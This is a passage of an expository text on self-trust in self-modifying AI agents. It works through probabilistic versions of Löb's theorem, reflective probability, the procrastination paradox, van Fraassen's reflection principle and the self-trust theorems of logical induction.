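For goals that can fail only at a definite time, Fallenstein's sequence comes close to meeting both requirements, because its theories all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal from some point on. For open-ended goals, the requirements conflict. To let its successor decide when to press the button, an agent must accept the successor's proof that somebody will press it later. If every agent in an endless chain can accept such proofs from the next, every agent can justify waiting, and nobody presses the button.

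## Do probabilities remove the obstacle?

An agent that acts only on proof can't use an unproved claim, however likely it is, whereas engineers often act on claims they haven't proved. If a parent could be 99 percent sure that its successor's proofs are reliable, it might reasonably build the successor without proving that they are. Löb's theorem is about provability, so it matters whether the theorem still holds when "provable" is replaced by "probable to at least a certain degree".

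### Where Löb's proof breaks

Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to the sentence φ. Suppose that the agent's language has a symbol for P, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. With a threshold of 0.9, the counterpart of Löb's theorem would be:

If T proves "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ", then T proves φ.

To repeat Löb's proof, we take a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if P(ψ) ≥ 0.95, then φ". Now assume P(ψ) ≥ 0.95.

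1. The agent is certain that ψ implies "if P(ψ) ≥ 0.95, then φ", because T proves this.
2. The agent therefore gives "if P(ψ) ≥ 0.95, then φ" a probability of at least 0.95.
3. The agent is certain that P(ψ) ≥ 0.95. **This step needs the inner recording rule.**
4. So P(φ) ≥ 0.95, and φ follows because T proves "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ".

Line 3 fails because an agent cannot always know its own probabilities exactly. At best, it can be certain that P(ψ) lies above every number smaller than the true value. If P(ψ) is 0.96, the agent is certain that P(ψ) > 0.955, which is enough for line 3. If P(ψ) is exactly 0.95, the agent is certain that P(ψ) > 0.9499 but may doubt that it reaches 0.95. The argument therefore gives φ whenever P(ψ) is greater than 0.95, but ψ also covers the case where P(ψ) equals 0.95. This missing case blocks Löb's next step, which was to conclude ψ. Using a different number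 in ψ would move the missing case to that number without removing it.

The probabilistic theorem is false when T can prove a little about the agent's own probabilities. Suppose T proves that the agent gives "0 = 1 is false" a probability above 0.9, and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Then T proves that P(0 = 1) is below 0.1. This disproves the first half of the claim "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", so T proves the whole claim. By the theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1. A proof-based agent has no such counterexample, because it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

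*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. But it also notes that results depending on Löb's theorem, such as the cooperation of the two FairBots, do not carry over directly.

The failure of the theorem removes one argument against trust, but it gives a parent no reason to trust its successor. In the counterexample, T can prove the claim about 0 = 1 only because the agent already rejects 0 = 1. A parent needs to know something about sentences it has not yet judged, such as "if A0 writes 2 and 6, then G". It also can't expect every instance of the schema "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" to hold, because some sentences with a probability of 90 percent are false.

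Part of the obstacle also remains when the probability is 1. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, study theories in which sentences can mention their own probabilities and every theorem must have probability 1. They show that no consistent theory of this kind can prove, for every φ, "if φ is provable, then P(φ) = 1". The case where φ is 0 = 1 again shows why. The theory proves P(0 = 1) = 0, so it would also prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem. To their knowledge, it is an open question whether such a theory could prove a conditional version, that φ has probability 1 *given* that φ is provable.

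### A probability function that describes itself

The argument about ψ assumed that an agent could know its own probabilities almost exactly. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that there is an assignment of probabilities that allows this. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate. Such a predicate would let one write the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not true.

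The four authors replace truth with probability. They require P to be *coherent*, which means that weights can be distributed over complete, consistent theories so that P(φ) is the total weight of the theories that contain φ. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how to recover these weights from P. We go through a list of all sentences, and whenever the theory built so far neither proves nor disproves a sentence, we add the sentence or its negation at random, with the probabilities P assigns them given the earlier choices. The finished theory contains φ with probability P(φ).

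We would also like P to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own values. The strongest version of this requirement is that, for all fractions a and b, P(φ) lies between a and b if and only if P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies between a and b". No coherent P can satisfy it. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If P(G) < 1, then P must assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", which is G itself, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", so the requirement implies that P(G) < 1, which is also a contradiction.

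The *reflection schema* keeps only one direction. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

To see why the schema tolerates liar-like sentences, let H be the sentence "P(H) < 0.3". If P(H) were below 0.3, the schema would give probability 1 to "P(H) < 0.3", which is H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.3, the schema would give probability 1 to "P(H) > 0.3", so P(H) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) must be exactly 0.3. An agent that uses P is then certain that P(H) lies within any open interval around 0.3, such as 0.299 to 0.301. But the schema does not determine whether P(H) is below 0.3, and the agent gives that claim a probability of 0.3 because the claim is H itself.

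*How to express self-referential probability* develops an alternative in which some sentences have no exact probability and the theory can give only a range, which may run from 0 to 1. The reflection schema gives more information, because every sentence still has a single value, which the agent knows to within any margin.

### Why such a function exists, and why nobody can compute it

The existence proof must show that some coherent function gives probability 1 to an accurate description of its own values. Let P′ be any coherent function that gives probability 1 to the axioms of T, and consider all the true statements of the form "P′(φ) lies between a and b". The acceptable responses to P′ are the coherent functions that give probability 1 to the axioms and to all of these statements, with the symbol P written in place of P′. A function that is an acceptable response to itself satisfies the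 reflection schema.

The sentence H is a simple example. If we guess that P(H) is below 0.3, H is true under that guess, and the only acceptable response is 1. If we guess a number above 0.3, it is 0. If we guess exactly 0.3, the list doesn't settle whether the value is slightly below 0.3, so every response from 0 to 1 is acceptable. On a graph of responses against guesses, the line stays at 1 until 0.3, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. It crosses the diagonal, where response and guess are equal, at 0.3.

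Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees a crossing for all sentences at once. It requires that every guess has at least one acceptable response and that any mixture of two acceptable responses to a guess is also acceptable. If a sequence of guesses converges and acceptable responses to them also converge, the limit of the responses must be an acceptable response to the limit of the guesses. The set of all coherent functions must also be *compact*, which roughly means that every infinite sequence of coherent functions has a subsequence that converges to a coherent function. The paper shows that all these conditions hold.

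The proof gives no method for finding P, and no program can compute P. If a program could calculate P(φ) to any required accuracy, we could repeat the procedure that builds a complete theory, but instead of choosing at random, always add one of φ and not-φ whose probability given the earlier choices is above one third. At least one always qualifies, and a close enough approximation identifies one. The program would then produce a complete and consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic. J. Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out.

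*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post presenting the draft, warns that the Löbian obstacle remains unresolved. It calls for a computable version of the theory and a demonstration of how a self-modifying agent would use it.

### What the function gets wrong about itself

The reflection schema is true of P, but an agent that uses P cannot believe this as a general statement. The *Walkthrough* reports that a contradiction follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the schema. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this result by showing that P must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies an inner version of the schema. A parent with such a P is therefore certain that the claim is false of its own beliefs, and equally certain that it is false of a successor that uses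 the same P.

Like Herreshoff's theories, P has the defect of describing only nonstandard models. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* derives this from a sentence G defined as "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the schema would give G probability 1, so P(G) must be 1. By the schema again, P gives probability 1 to "P(G) > 0.9", to "P(G) > 0.99", to "P(G) > 0.999" and so on. The weights on complete theories are *countably additive*, which implies that if each claim on an infinite list has probability 1, all of them together do too. Since G also has probability 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1 and yet closer to 1 than any ordinary fraction below 1, which is true of no ordinary number.

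The post traces the problem to countable additivity. If the weights need only add up correctly for finitely many alternatives, one can distribute them over theories about the ordinary numbers and keep a version of the schema. But then being certain of each of infinitely many cases no longer guarantees certainty that they all hold, much as Herreshoff's agents could prove every case of ψ(n) but not the general claim. Other probability functions that consider only the ordinary whole numbers have a different problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines a well-known framework of this kind, by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, and uses Tarski's theorem to show that no formula of arithmetic defines its probability functions, so no program can compute them.

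### Nobody presses the button, again

In 2014 Fallenstein showed that Christiano's probabilistic logic allows a form of the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a short argument for a similar result in a related system, where agents consult an *oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. A similar argument works for any P that satisfies the reflection schema.

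Suppose each agent in an endless line waits if P assigns probability at least 0.99 to a later agent pressing the button, and presses it otherwise. Let Bₙ be the sentence "some agent at step n or later presses the button".

1. Suppose P(Bₙ) is below 0.99.
2. A press at step n + 1 or later is also a press at step n or later, so P(Bₙ₊₁) is no higher than P(Bₙ), and is also below 0.99.
3. By the reflection schema, P gives probability 1 to "P(Bₙ₊₁) < 0.99".
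4. By the agents' code, this means that the agent at step n presses, so P(Bₙ) = 1.
5. That contradicts line 1, so P(Bₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n.

Every agent therefore waits and nobody presses the button, although for every step P assigns at least 99 percent probability to a later press. The argument requires only that P's estimates of its own values are close to correct and that each agent relies on P's probabilities for the rest of the line. It doesn't use the soundness schema or any claim about proofs, and it also works with a threshold of 1 instead of 0.99. For the oracles, the post points out that an answer can be consistent even if, according to it, no particular agent presses but somebody eventually does. This is the probabilistic counterpart of ω-inconsistency.

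A deadline still prevents the delay, because P gives probability 0 to a useful press after the deadline.

### Deferring to a later self

A parent that trusts its successor's probabilities is in much the same position as a person who trusts their own future opinions. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for that case in 1984. His *reflection principle*, which is separate from the reflection schema, says that if you suppose that your later probability for φ will be a, your present probability for φ should also be a:

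P_now(φ | P_later(φ) = a) = a.

If the heating program assumes that it will give frost a 30 percent chance after reading tonight's thermometer, then under that assumption it should give frost a 30 percent chance now. This follows from ordinary probability theory if the program is certain that it will learn only the reading and update on it correctly, because its later probability is then its present probability given the reading.

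*Diachronic Rationality* (Maher, 1992) describes an argument for the principle based on bets. Suppose your current probability for φ, given that you will later assign it 0.9, is 0.5. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from you for $50 that pays $100 if φ is true, with the sale void unless your later probability is 0.9. If your probability does become 0.9, you will buy the ticket back for $90 and lose $40 whether or not φ is true. With a small extra bet on whether your probability will become 0.9, the bookmaker also gains if it doesn't.

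The principle has exceptions. Maher's example is a person who expects to become sure, after ten drinks, that they can drive safely. Cieśliński and colleagues repeat a similar case in which a drug makes people confident that they can fly. In both cases the person should discount the later opinion now, and any profit a bookmaker made from them would be due to the drink or the drug. Critics had raised cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to them and generalised the principle without relying on bets.

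Expected memory loss is an exception that involves no error in reasoning. Suppose the heating program's log shows that an engineer has just serviced the boiler, so the program assigns a breakdown a probability of 1 percent. The program can also predict that the log will be erased tonight and that it will then assign 10 percent. It should still assign 1 percent now, because it has information that it will lack later. Monton (2002) discusses a more disputed case, Sleeping Beauty. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday only if a fair coin lands tails. On Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that when she wakes on Monday, unsure which day it is, she should give heads 1/3. She can foresee this on Sunday, so the principle would require her to give heads 1/3 then too.

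Even an agent with perfect memory cannot follow the principle without restriction for self-referential sentences. Cieśliński and colleagues consider the case where the later and present probabilities are the same, which van Fraassen had thought uncontroversial. The sentence G, "P(G) < 1", is again an example.

1. Given that P(G) = 1, G is false, so its conditional probability is 0. The principle requires 1.
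2. The principle applies only to suppositions with a probability above 0, so "P(G) = 1" must have probability 0.
3. But "P(G) = 1" is the negation of G, so P(G) = 1.
4. The agent has now proved "P(G) = 1", so it must give this sentence probability 1, which contradicts line 2.

Replacing exact values with ranges such as "between 0.9 and 1" also leads to a contradiction. The same problem arises for the principle for later probabilities, because an agent may learn nothing in the meantime and keep the same probabilities. A parent therefore can't fully defer, on every sentence, to a successor with exactly the same beliefs. It would need a weaker form of deference that allows for small errors near a threshold, as in the self-trust theorem for logical inductors.

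### How sure must the parent be?

A parent can't prove in T that T is consistent, but it can give that claim a probability. A coherent P may give it 99 percent, because T, if consistent, does not prove the claim. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. In the register example, success earns $20, a wrong pair of numbers costs $1,000, and not building the successor leaves $0. Suppose the successor is sure to act, and let p be the parent's confidence that its proofs are right. On average, building it earns

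20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars,

which is above zero if p is greater than 1,000/1,020, or about 98.04 percent. With 99 percent confidence, the parent expects to gain $9.80.

In a longer line of successors, the result depends on what the parent is unsure about. Suppose each generation has an independent 0.1 percent chance of introducing an error, for example by miscopying a line of code, and any such error leads to a wrong pair. The chance that n generations make no error is 0.999ⁿ. After 19 generations it is 98.12 percent, and the expected gain is about 79 cents. After 20 it is 98.02 percent, and the expected loss is about 21 cents. A longer line has a positive expected gain only if later generations are less likely to introduce errors, which is the idea behind an error budget.

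Doubt about T itself does not build up in this way if all generations use T, because T's errors then affect either all of them or none. If the parent assigns a 1 percent chance to T being unsound, its confidence stays at 99 percent however many generations follow. With both this 1 percent doubt and a 0.1 percent risk per generation, the parent can accept 9 generations.

The condition that the successor is sure to act is important. Suppose the problem is hard enough that, if T is consistent, the successor has only a 10 percent chance of finding a proof and otherwise does nothing. If T is inconsistent, the successor is sure to find a proof of something, and we can assume that it writes the wrong numbers. If the chance that T is inconsistent is 1 percent, the chance of a correct write is 9.9 percent and the chance of a wrong one is 1 percent, so the parent's expected loss is $8.02. When the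 successor does act, its proof is right only about 91 percent of the time. The parent therefore needs the probability that a proof is right given that the successor acts on it, which can be much lower than its confidence in T.

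## What does logical induction prove about trust in future beliefs?

A parent deciding whether to build a successor needs to know how likely a conclusion is to be right, given that the successor has reached it. Logical induction gives this kind of answer for one special case, in which the successor is the same reasoner after more time to think. Its probabilities are also computable, unlike those of Christiano's self-describing function.

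A second drawback of a coherent probability function is that it can require more calculation than an agent has time for. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, T proves it by calculation, so a coherent function that is certain of T's axioms must give φ probability 1. A person who hasn't done the calculation should give it about 10 percent. This is *logical uncertainty*, which more thinking can remove without any new observation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, contrasts it with the verdict of a program like FairBot, which either finds a proof within its limit or doesn't. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that are still open.

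### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each numbered day is a step of a computation. On each day, a *deductive process* outputs a finite list of sentences that includes all those from earlier days. For example, the list on day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters.

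On the same day, the reasoner publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A price of 0.7 means the reasoner will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner should set good prices long before the deductive process proves or disproves φ.

A *trader* is a program for profiting from bad prices. For each day n, it outputs a rule that specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any prices. The program must be *efficiently computable*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices causes only a tiny change in the number of shares traded. For example, a trader may not buy one share at every price below 50 cents and sell one at every price of 50 cents or more.

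We value shares in undecided sentences separately in each *plausible world*. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that makes every sentence on the published list true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

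Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof appears on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and a world in which its nine shares are worthless is still plausible, so its net worth could be as low as −$4.50. On day 10 it has spent $5 on ten shares that are certainly worth $10. From then on it gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

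A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and "PA is inconsistent" costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. In every plausible world, exactly one of the sentences is true, so the shares are worth $10. The trader gains $5 without knowing anything about PA, and if the prices stay the same, it can repeat the trade every day.

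Garrabrant and colleagues call a computable sequence of prices a *logical inductor* if it meets the *logical induction criterion*, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market by making unlimited profits with limited risk. This criterion relaxes the one in the bookmaker arguments that philosophers use to defend the laws of probability, which require that no bookmaker at all can guarantee a profit. That requirement is too strict, since a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can guarantee a profit.

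### What the criterion forces the prices to do

Many properties follow from the criterion because some trader could exploit a market that lacked them. For instance, the price of every sentence must converge to a limit. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price, and repeat this forever. The limiting prices, written P∞(φ), form a coherent probability function that gives every theorem of T probability 1.

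A more useful property concerns sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that are efficiently computable, which means a program can write down φₙ quickly. A proof of φₙ may still be enormously long. For example, φₙ might state that a certain slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n. If every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n, approaches 1 as n grows.

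To see why, suppose that Pₙ(φₙ) fell below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of these days, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 10 cents, and start again. It would never risk more than 90 cents at once, and its profits would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

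A parent could use this property if it can list claims such as "if the successor takes action n, the pipes will not freeze". If T proves every claim on the list, the inductor eventually gives each a high probability without waiting for its proof. This doesn't require a general rule that whatever T proves is true.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

The algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues computes prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, which isn't obviously possible. It combines all the traders into a single one, called the firm, and chooses prices at which the firm can hardly profit.

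The algorithm first needs a list of the traders. No general method can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program fails to produce a valid trading rule within its limit, it makes no trade that day. The list then includes every efficiently computable trader, and the firm uses only the first n traders on the list on day n.

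Some traders risk ever larger sums, so the firm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each copy's trades so that the copy loses no more than its budget in any plausible world. The firm then multiplies the trades of the copy of trader k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b), which limits the combined losses of all the copies to $2.

If any trader on the list exploits the market, its losses never exceed some budget b, so its copy with a large enough budget can make the same trades. The firm gets a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit, which is still unlimited, and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm exploits the market too. So it is enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

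The algorithm has to set prices based on the firm's orders, but those orders depend on the prices. Suppose the firm's order for some sentence at price p is 3 − 5p shares. At 40 cents it buys one share, at 80 cents it sells one, and at 60 cents it does nothing, so the algorithm would choose 60 cents. If the firm wants to buy two shares at any price, the algorithm chooses $1, because a buyer cannot gain at that price.

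For many sentences at once, we can adjust each price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem requires this adjustment to be continuous, which it is because the traders' rules are continuous. The theorem then guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either makes no trade in a sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, so it makes no profit in any world.

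A computer can approximate these prices with fractions. It searches through all finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader.

Every step is a finite calculation, but the search is far too slow to be practical. The number of truth assignments to check can double with each additional sentence, and the firm takes on another trader every day. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can run but that still serves as a model for practical ones. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical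 Non-Omniscience*, add that the inductor's belief updates are not very transparent. To find out why its beliefs about a rewrite changed, a person would have to trace the orders of a huge number of traders.

### Knowing its own prices

The prices are the output of a program, so T can express claims about them, and these claims have prices too. The inductor's *introspection* theorem concerns its beliefs about today's prices. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, two fractions a and b, and a margin δₙ that shrinks towards zero. There is then an error εₙ, which also shrinks towards zero, such that:

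- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b, and at least δₙ away from both, the inductor gives "a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b" a probability above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside that range by at least δₙ, the inductor gives the same claim a probability below εₙ.

This is only an approximate version of the reflection schema, because on any given day a logical inductor may still be wrong about its own prices.

Liar-like sentences show why the margin is necessary. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were 70 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share each time and collect $1. If it were 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell a share each time and never have to pay out. The price must therefore approach 80 cents, so closely that no continuous trader can profit from knowing which side it will fall on. If traders could switch abruptly from buying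 to selling at 80 cents, no price would be stable.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a human version. A friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 percent." If you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to doubt it, and if you become confident that it is false, you have reason to believe it. Your probability should end up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80.

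### Trusting later prices

To compare present and future beliefs, we need a function f that picks a later day f(n) for each day n, such as f(n) = 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues call f a *deferral function* if a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. We also need expected values for unknown quantities. If X lies between 0 and 1, the inductor's expected value for X on day n, written Eₙ(X), is the average of its prices that day for the n claims "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n".

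For every efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the difference between the following two quantities shrinks to zero:

Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)).

A sentence's current price approaches the price the inductor expects it to have later. A lasting gap would allow an almost riskless trade. Suppose φₙ costs 40 cents today, but its expected later price is 60 cents. A trader buys one share of φₙ and sells 1/n of a share in each of the n claims that make up the expected value, for a total of 60 cents. On day f(n) it sells its share of φₙ at the market price, which covers what it owes on the claims to within 1/n of a dollar. The trader keeps about 20 cents, whatever that price is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for expected values of other quantities.

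This result still allows the later probability to carry no information about whether φ is true. Suppose an inductor gives φ a probability of 50 percent today and expects to give it either 90 or 10 percent later, with equal chances and regardless of whether φ is true. The average is still 50 percent. A parent that wants to rely on the later probability needs to know that φ is likely to be true *when that probability is high*.

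The *self-trust theorem* provides this:

Eₙ( **1**(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ( Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the present day, and f(n) is the later day.
- φₙ is the nth sentence in an efficiently computable sequence.
- P_f(n)(φₙ) is the price that φₙ will have on the later day.
- pₙ is a threshold between 0 and 1, such as 0.95. It may vary from day to day and may depend continuously on the market's prices so far.
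- **1**(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind(x > p) is a gradual test of whether x is greater than p. It is 0 if x is at most p, rises in a straight line to 1 as x goes from p to p + δₙ, and stays at 1 above that. The width δₙ is a positive fraction that a program can compute efficiently for each n.
- Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n.
- ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right side, but only by an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

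Suppose φₙ is the claim that a new scheduling routine keeps the pipes from freezing, the threshold is 0.95, and δₙ is 0.01. Today the inductor assigns a 20 percent chance to the later price being above 0.96 and an 80 percent chance to its being below 0.95. The theorem then implies that the inductor's present probability for "the routine is safe and the later price is high" is at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, minus the error. If the error is zero, dividing by 0.2 gives at least a 95 percent probability that the routine is safe, given that the later price is high. This is roughly a one-sided version of van Fraassen's reflection principle.

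Dividing by the probability of a high later price also magnifies the error. With an error of 0.001, the guarantee in this example falls from 95 to 94.5 percent. But if the inductor assigns a probability of just 0.1 percent to a high later price, the right side is 0.00095, and the same error leaves no guarantee. The theorem is therefore weak for verdicts to which the inductor assigns very low probability, even though a parent might particularly want to rely on a later self's surprising verdicts.

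The gradual test keeps the theorem from applying where trust would be a mistake. Let φₙ be "on day f(n), the price of φₙ is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so the inductor shouldn't give φₙ a probability of 50 percent conditional on such a price. An abrupt test at 50 cents would therefore make the theorem false. A gradual test of fixed width gives almost no weight to a later price barely above 50 cents, so both sides of the formula are close to zero. If we lower the threshold to 49 cents and let the test reach 1 at 49.5, a later price near 50 cents gets full weight, and the inductor gives φₙ a probability of about 50 percent, as the theorem requires.

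### What it believes about its own theory

For a safety goal such as keeping the pipes from freezing, a parent needs to know that its successor's theory is consistent. Let Con(m) be the claim that no proof in T of m or fewer symbols derives a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if T is consistent and g is any computable function, however fast it grows, then Pₙ(Con(g(n))) approaches 1 as n grows.

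Each of these claims is a theorem, because T can prove it by checking every string of up to g(n) symbols. Each claim is short, since it can specify g(n) with a program instead of writing out the number. The inductor therefore learns to accept the claims long before anyone could complete the checks.

The result also covers theories stronger than T. An inductor given only theorems of PA comes to assign high probability to ZFC having no short contradictions, provided that ZFC is consistent. A parent can therefore gain confidence in a successor that uses a stronger theory, which the hierarchy T+α never allowed. But this confidence covers only the stronger theory's consistency, not its soundness, and only for proofs up to a given length.

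If we give a logical inductor an efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, it learns to give "the nth theory is inconsistent" a probability near 1 by day n, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. A program that assumed every theory to be consistent until it found a contradiction would make the same predictions as the inductor about consistent theories, but it would be wrong about each inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction.

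The inductor is less certain that T has no contradiction of any length. If T is sound, it neither proves nor refutes this claim, and the limiting probability of any such sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of "T is consistent" fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, collecting more and more shares for less than $1 in total. Since T never refutes its own consistency, there is always a plausible world in which every share pays $1, so the trader would exploit the market. Similarly, a trader who sells shares as the price approaches $1 keeps the limit below 1.

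The criterion doesn't require the limit to be close to 1. The deductive process never rules out nonstandard models in which some number larger than every ordinary number encodes a contradiction, so the inductor never rules them out either. Herreshoff's agents had a worse version of this problem. They could prove each case of ZF's consistency but were certain that the general claim was false, whereas the inductor leaves that claim open.

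No algorithm can always remove this uncertainty. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should approach certainty in a true claim about all numbers as it checks more cases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this for every such claim and also have coherent beliefs in the limit.

Suppose the heating program's successor accepts only proofs up to some length, and the pipes must stay safe for a thousand years. The parent then needs only Con(m) for some large m, and the inductor can become almost certain of that. The parent has to rely on the probability of full consistency if the pipes must never freeze and the proofs may have any length. That probability might be 99 percent or 60 percent.

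### Why Löb's theorem is not violated

A logical inductor doesn't avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem. If T doesn't prove φ, it doesn't prove □φ → φ either. In the limit, the inductor gives probability 1 only to theorems, so the limiting probability of □φ → φ is below 1. When φ is "0 = 1", this instance of the soundness schema is equivalent to the consistency of T, which the inductor leaves uncertain.

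The self-trust theorem concerns future prices instead of provability. T doesn't have to prove "if the later price of φ is above 0.95, then φ", which is false for some φ. The inductor only expects sentences whose later price is that high to be true often enough to justify the price.

A probabilistic version of Löb's argument would depend on the sentence ψₙ, defined as "if Pₙ(ψₙ) ≥ 0.95, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, ψₙ is equivalent to "Pₙ(ψₙ) < 0.95", a liar-like sentence of the same kind as χₙ. The inductor's price for ψₙ approaches 95 cents, while its price for "0 = 1" approaches zero. As explained earlier, the inductor can't determine whether Pₙ(ψₙ) reaches 0.95 exactly, so Löb's argument fails.

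### Guarantees without dates

All these theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. For any error we name, there is a day after which the inductor stays within it, but the theorems don't specify that day. A logical inductor remains one even if we replace all its prices for the first million days with zeros. A parent deciding on day 1,000 whether to accept a rewrite therefore can't conclude anything about that day's prices from the criterion alone.

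Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate a safe waiting time for each sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin, and return a day after which the price of φ, if φ is a theorem, is always within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether T proves φ by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries smaller and smaller margins, and looks for a day after the returned one on which the price is more than the margin below $1. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price has a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a theory like PA, so the supposed program can't exist.

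The theorems also apply to sequences of questions, whereas a parent may face a single irreversible choice. We can turn one question into a sequence by asking it again every day, but the guarantee still applies only to sufficiently late days. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to know, for any particular sentence and day, whether the inductor has already learned the relevant pattern.

The most serious restriction for self-modification is that P_f(n) is the output of the same algorithm with the same deductive process, run for longer. A successor may have different code. If it is another logical inductor over T, the two will eventually agree on everything that T proves or refutes, but they may settle on different probabilities for sentences that T leaves open, such as its own consistency. The self-trust theorem gives neither of them a reason to defer to the other. If the heating program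 replaces the part that calculates its prices, P_f(n) still refers to the prices the old code would have calculated, and the theorem gives the program no reason to trust the new ones.

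## Does a logical inductor trust its own future actions?

The self-trust theorem is about a logical inductor's later beliefs, but a parent considering a rewrite has to compare the actions it would take with those of its successor. If the inductor's prices determine its actions, trusting its later prices seems to give it a reason to trust its later choices. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited theorem of this kind, and Alex Appel wrote it up with nine obstacles to a more general one. Eisenstat's theorem is a tiling result because an agent that expects to do at least as well by making its own choices has no motive to let another agent make them.

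### An agent with two actions

On each turn t, the agent takes action 0 or action 1. For the heating program, these could mean leaving the boiler off or on for the next hour. A utility function U gives every infinite sequence of actions a value between 0 and 1. Since U takes only actions as input, its formula must also describe the weather, the boiler and everything else that matters.

U must be computable and continuous. Continuity means that the first t actions determine the value to within a margin that shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, hour t might count for 1/2^t of the total.

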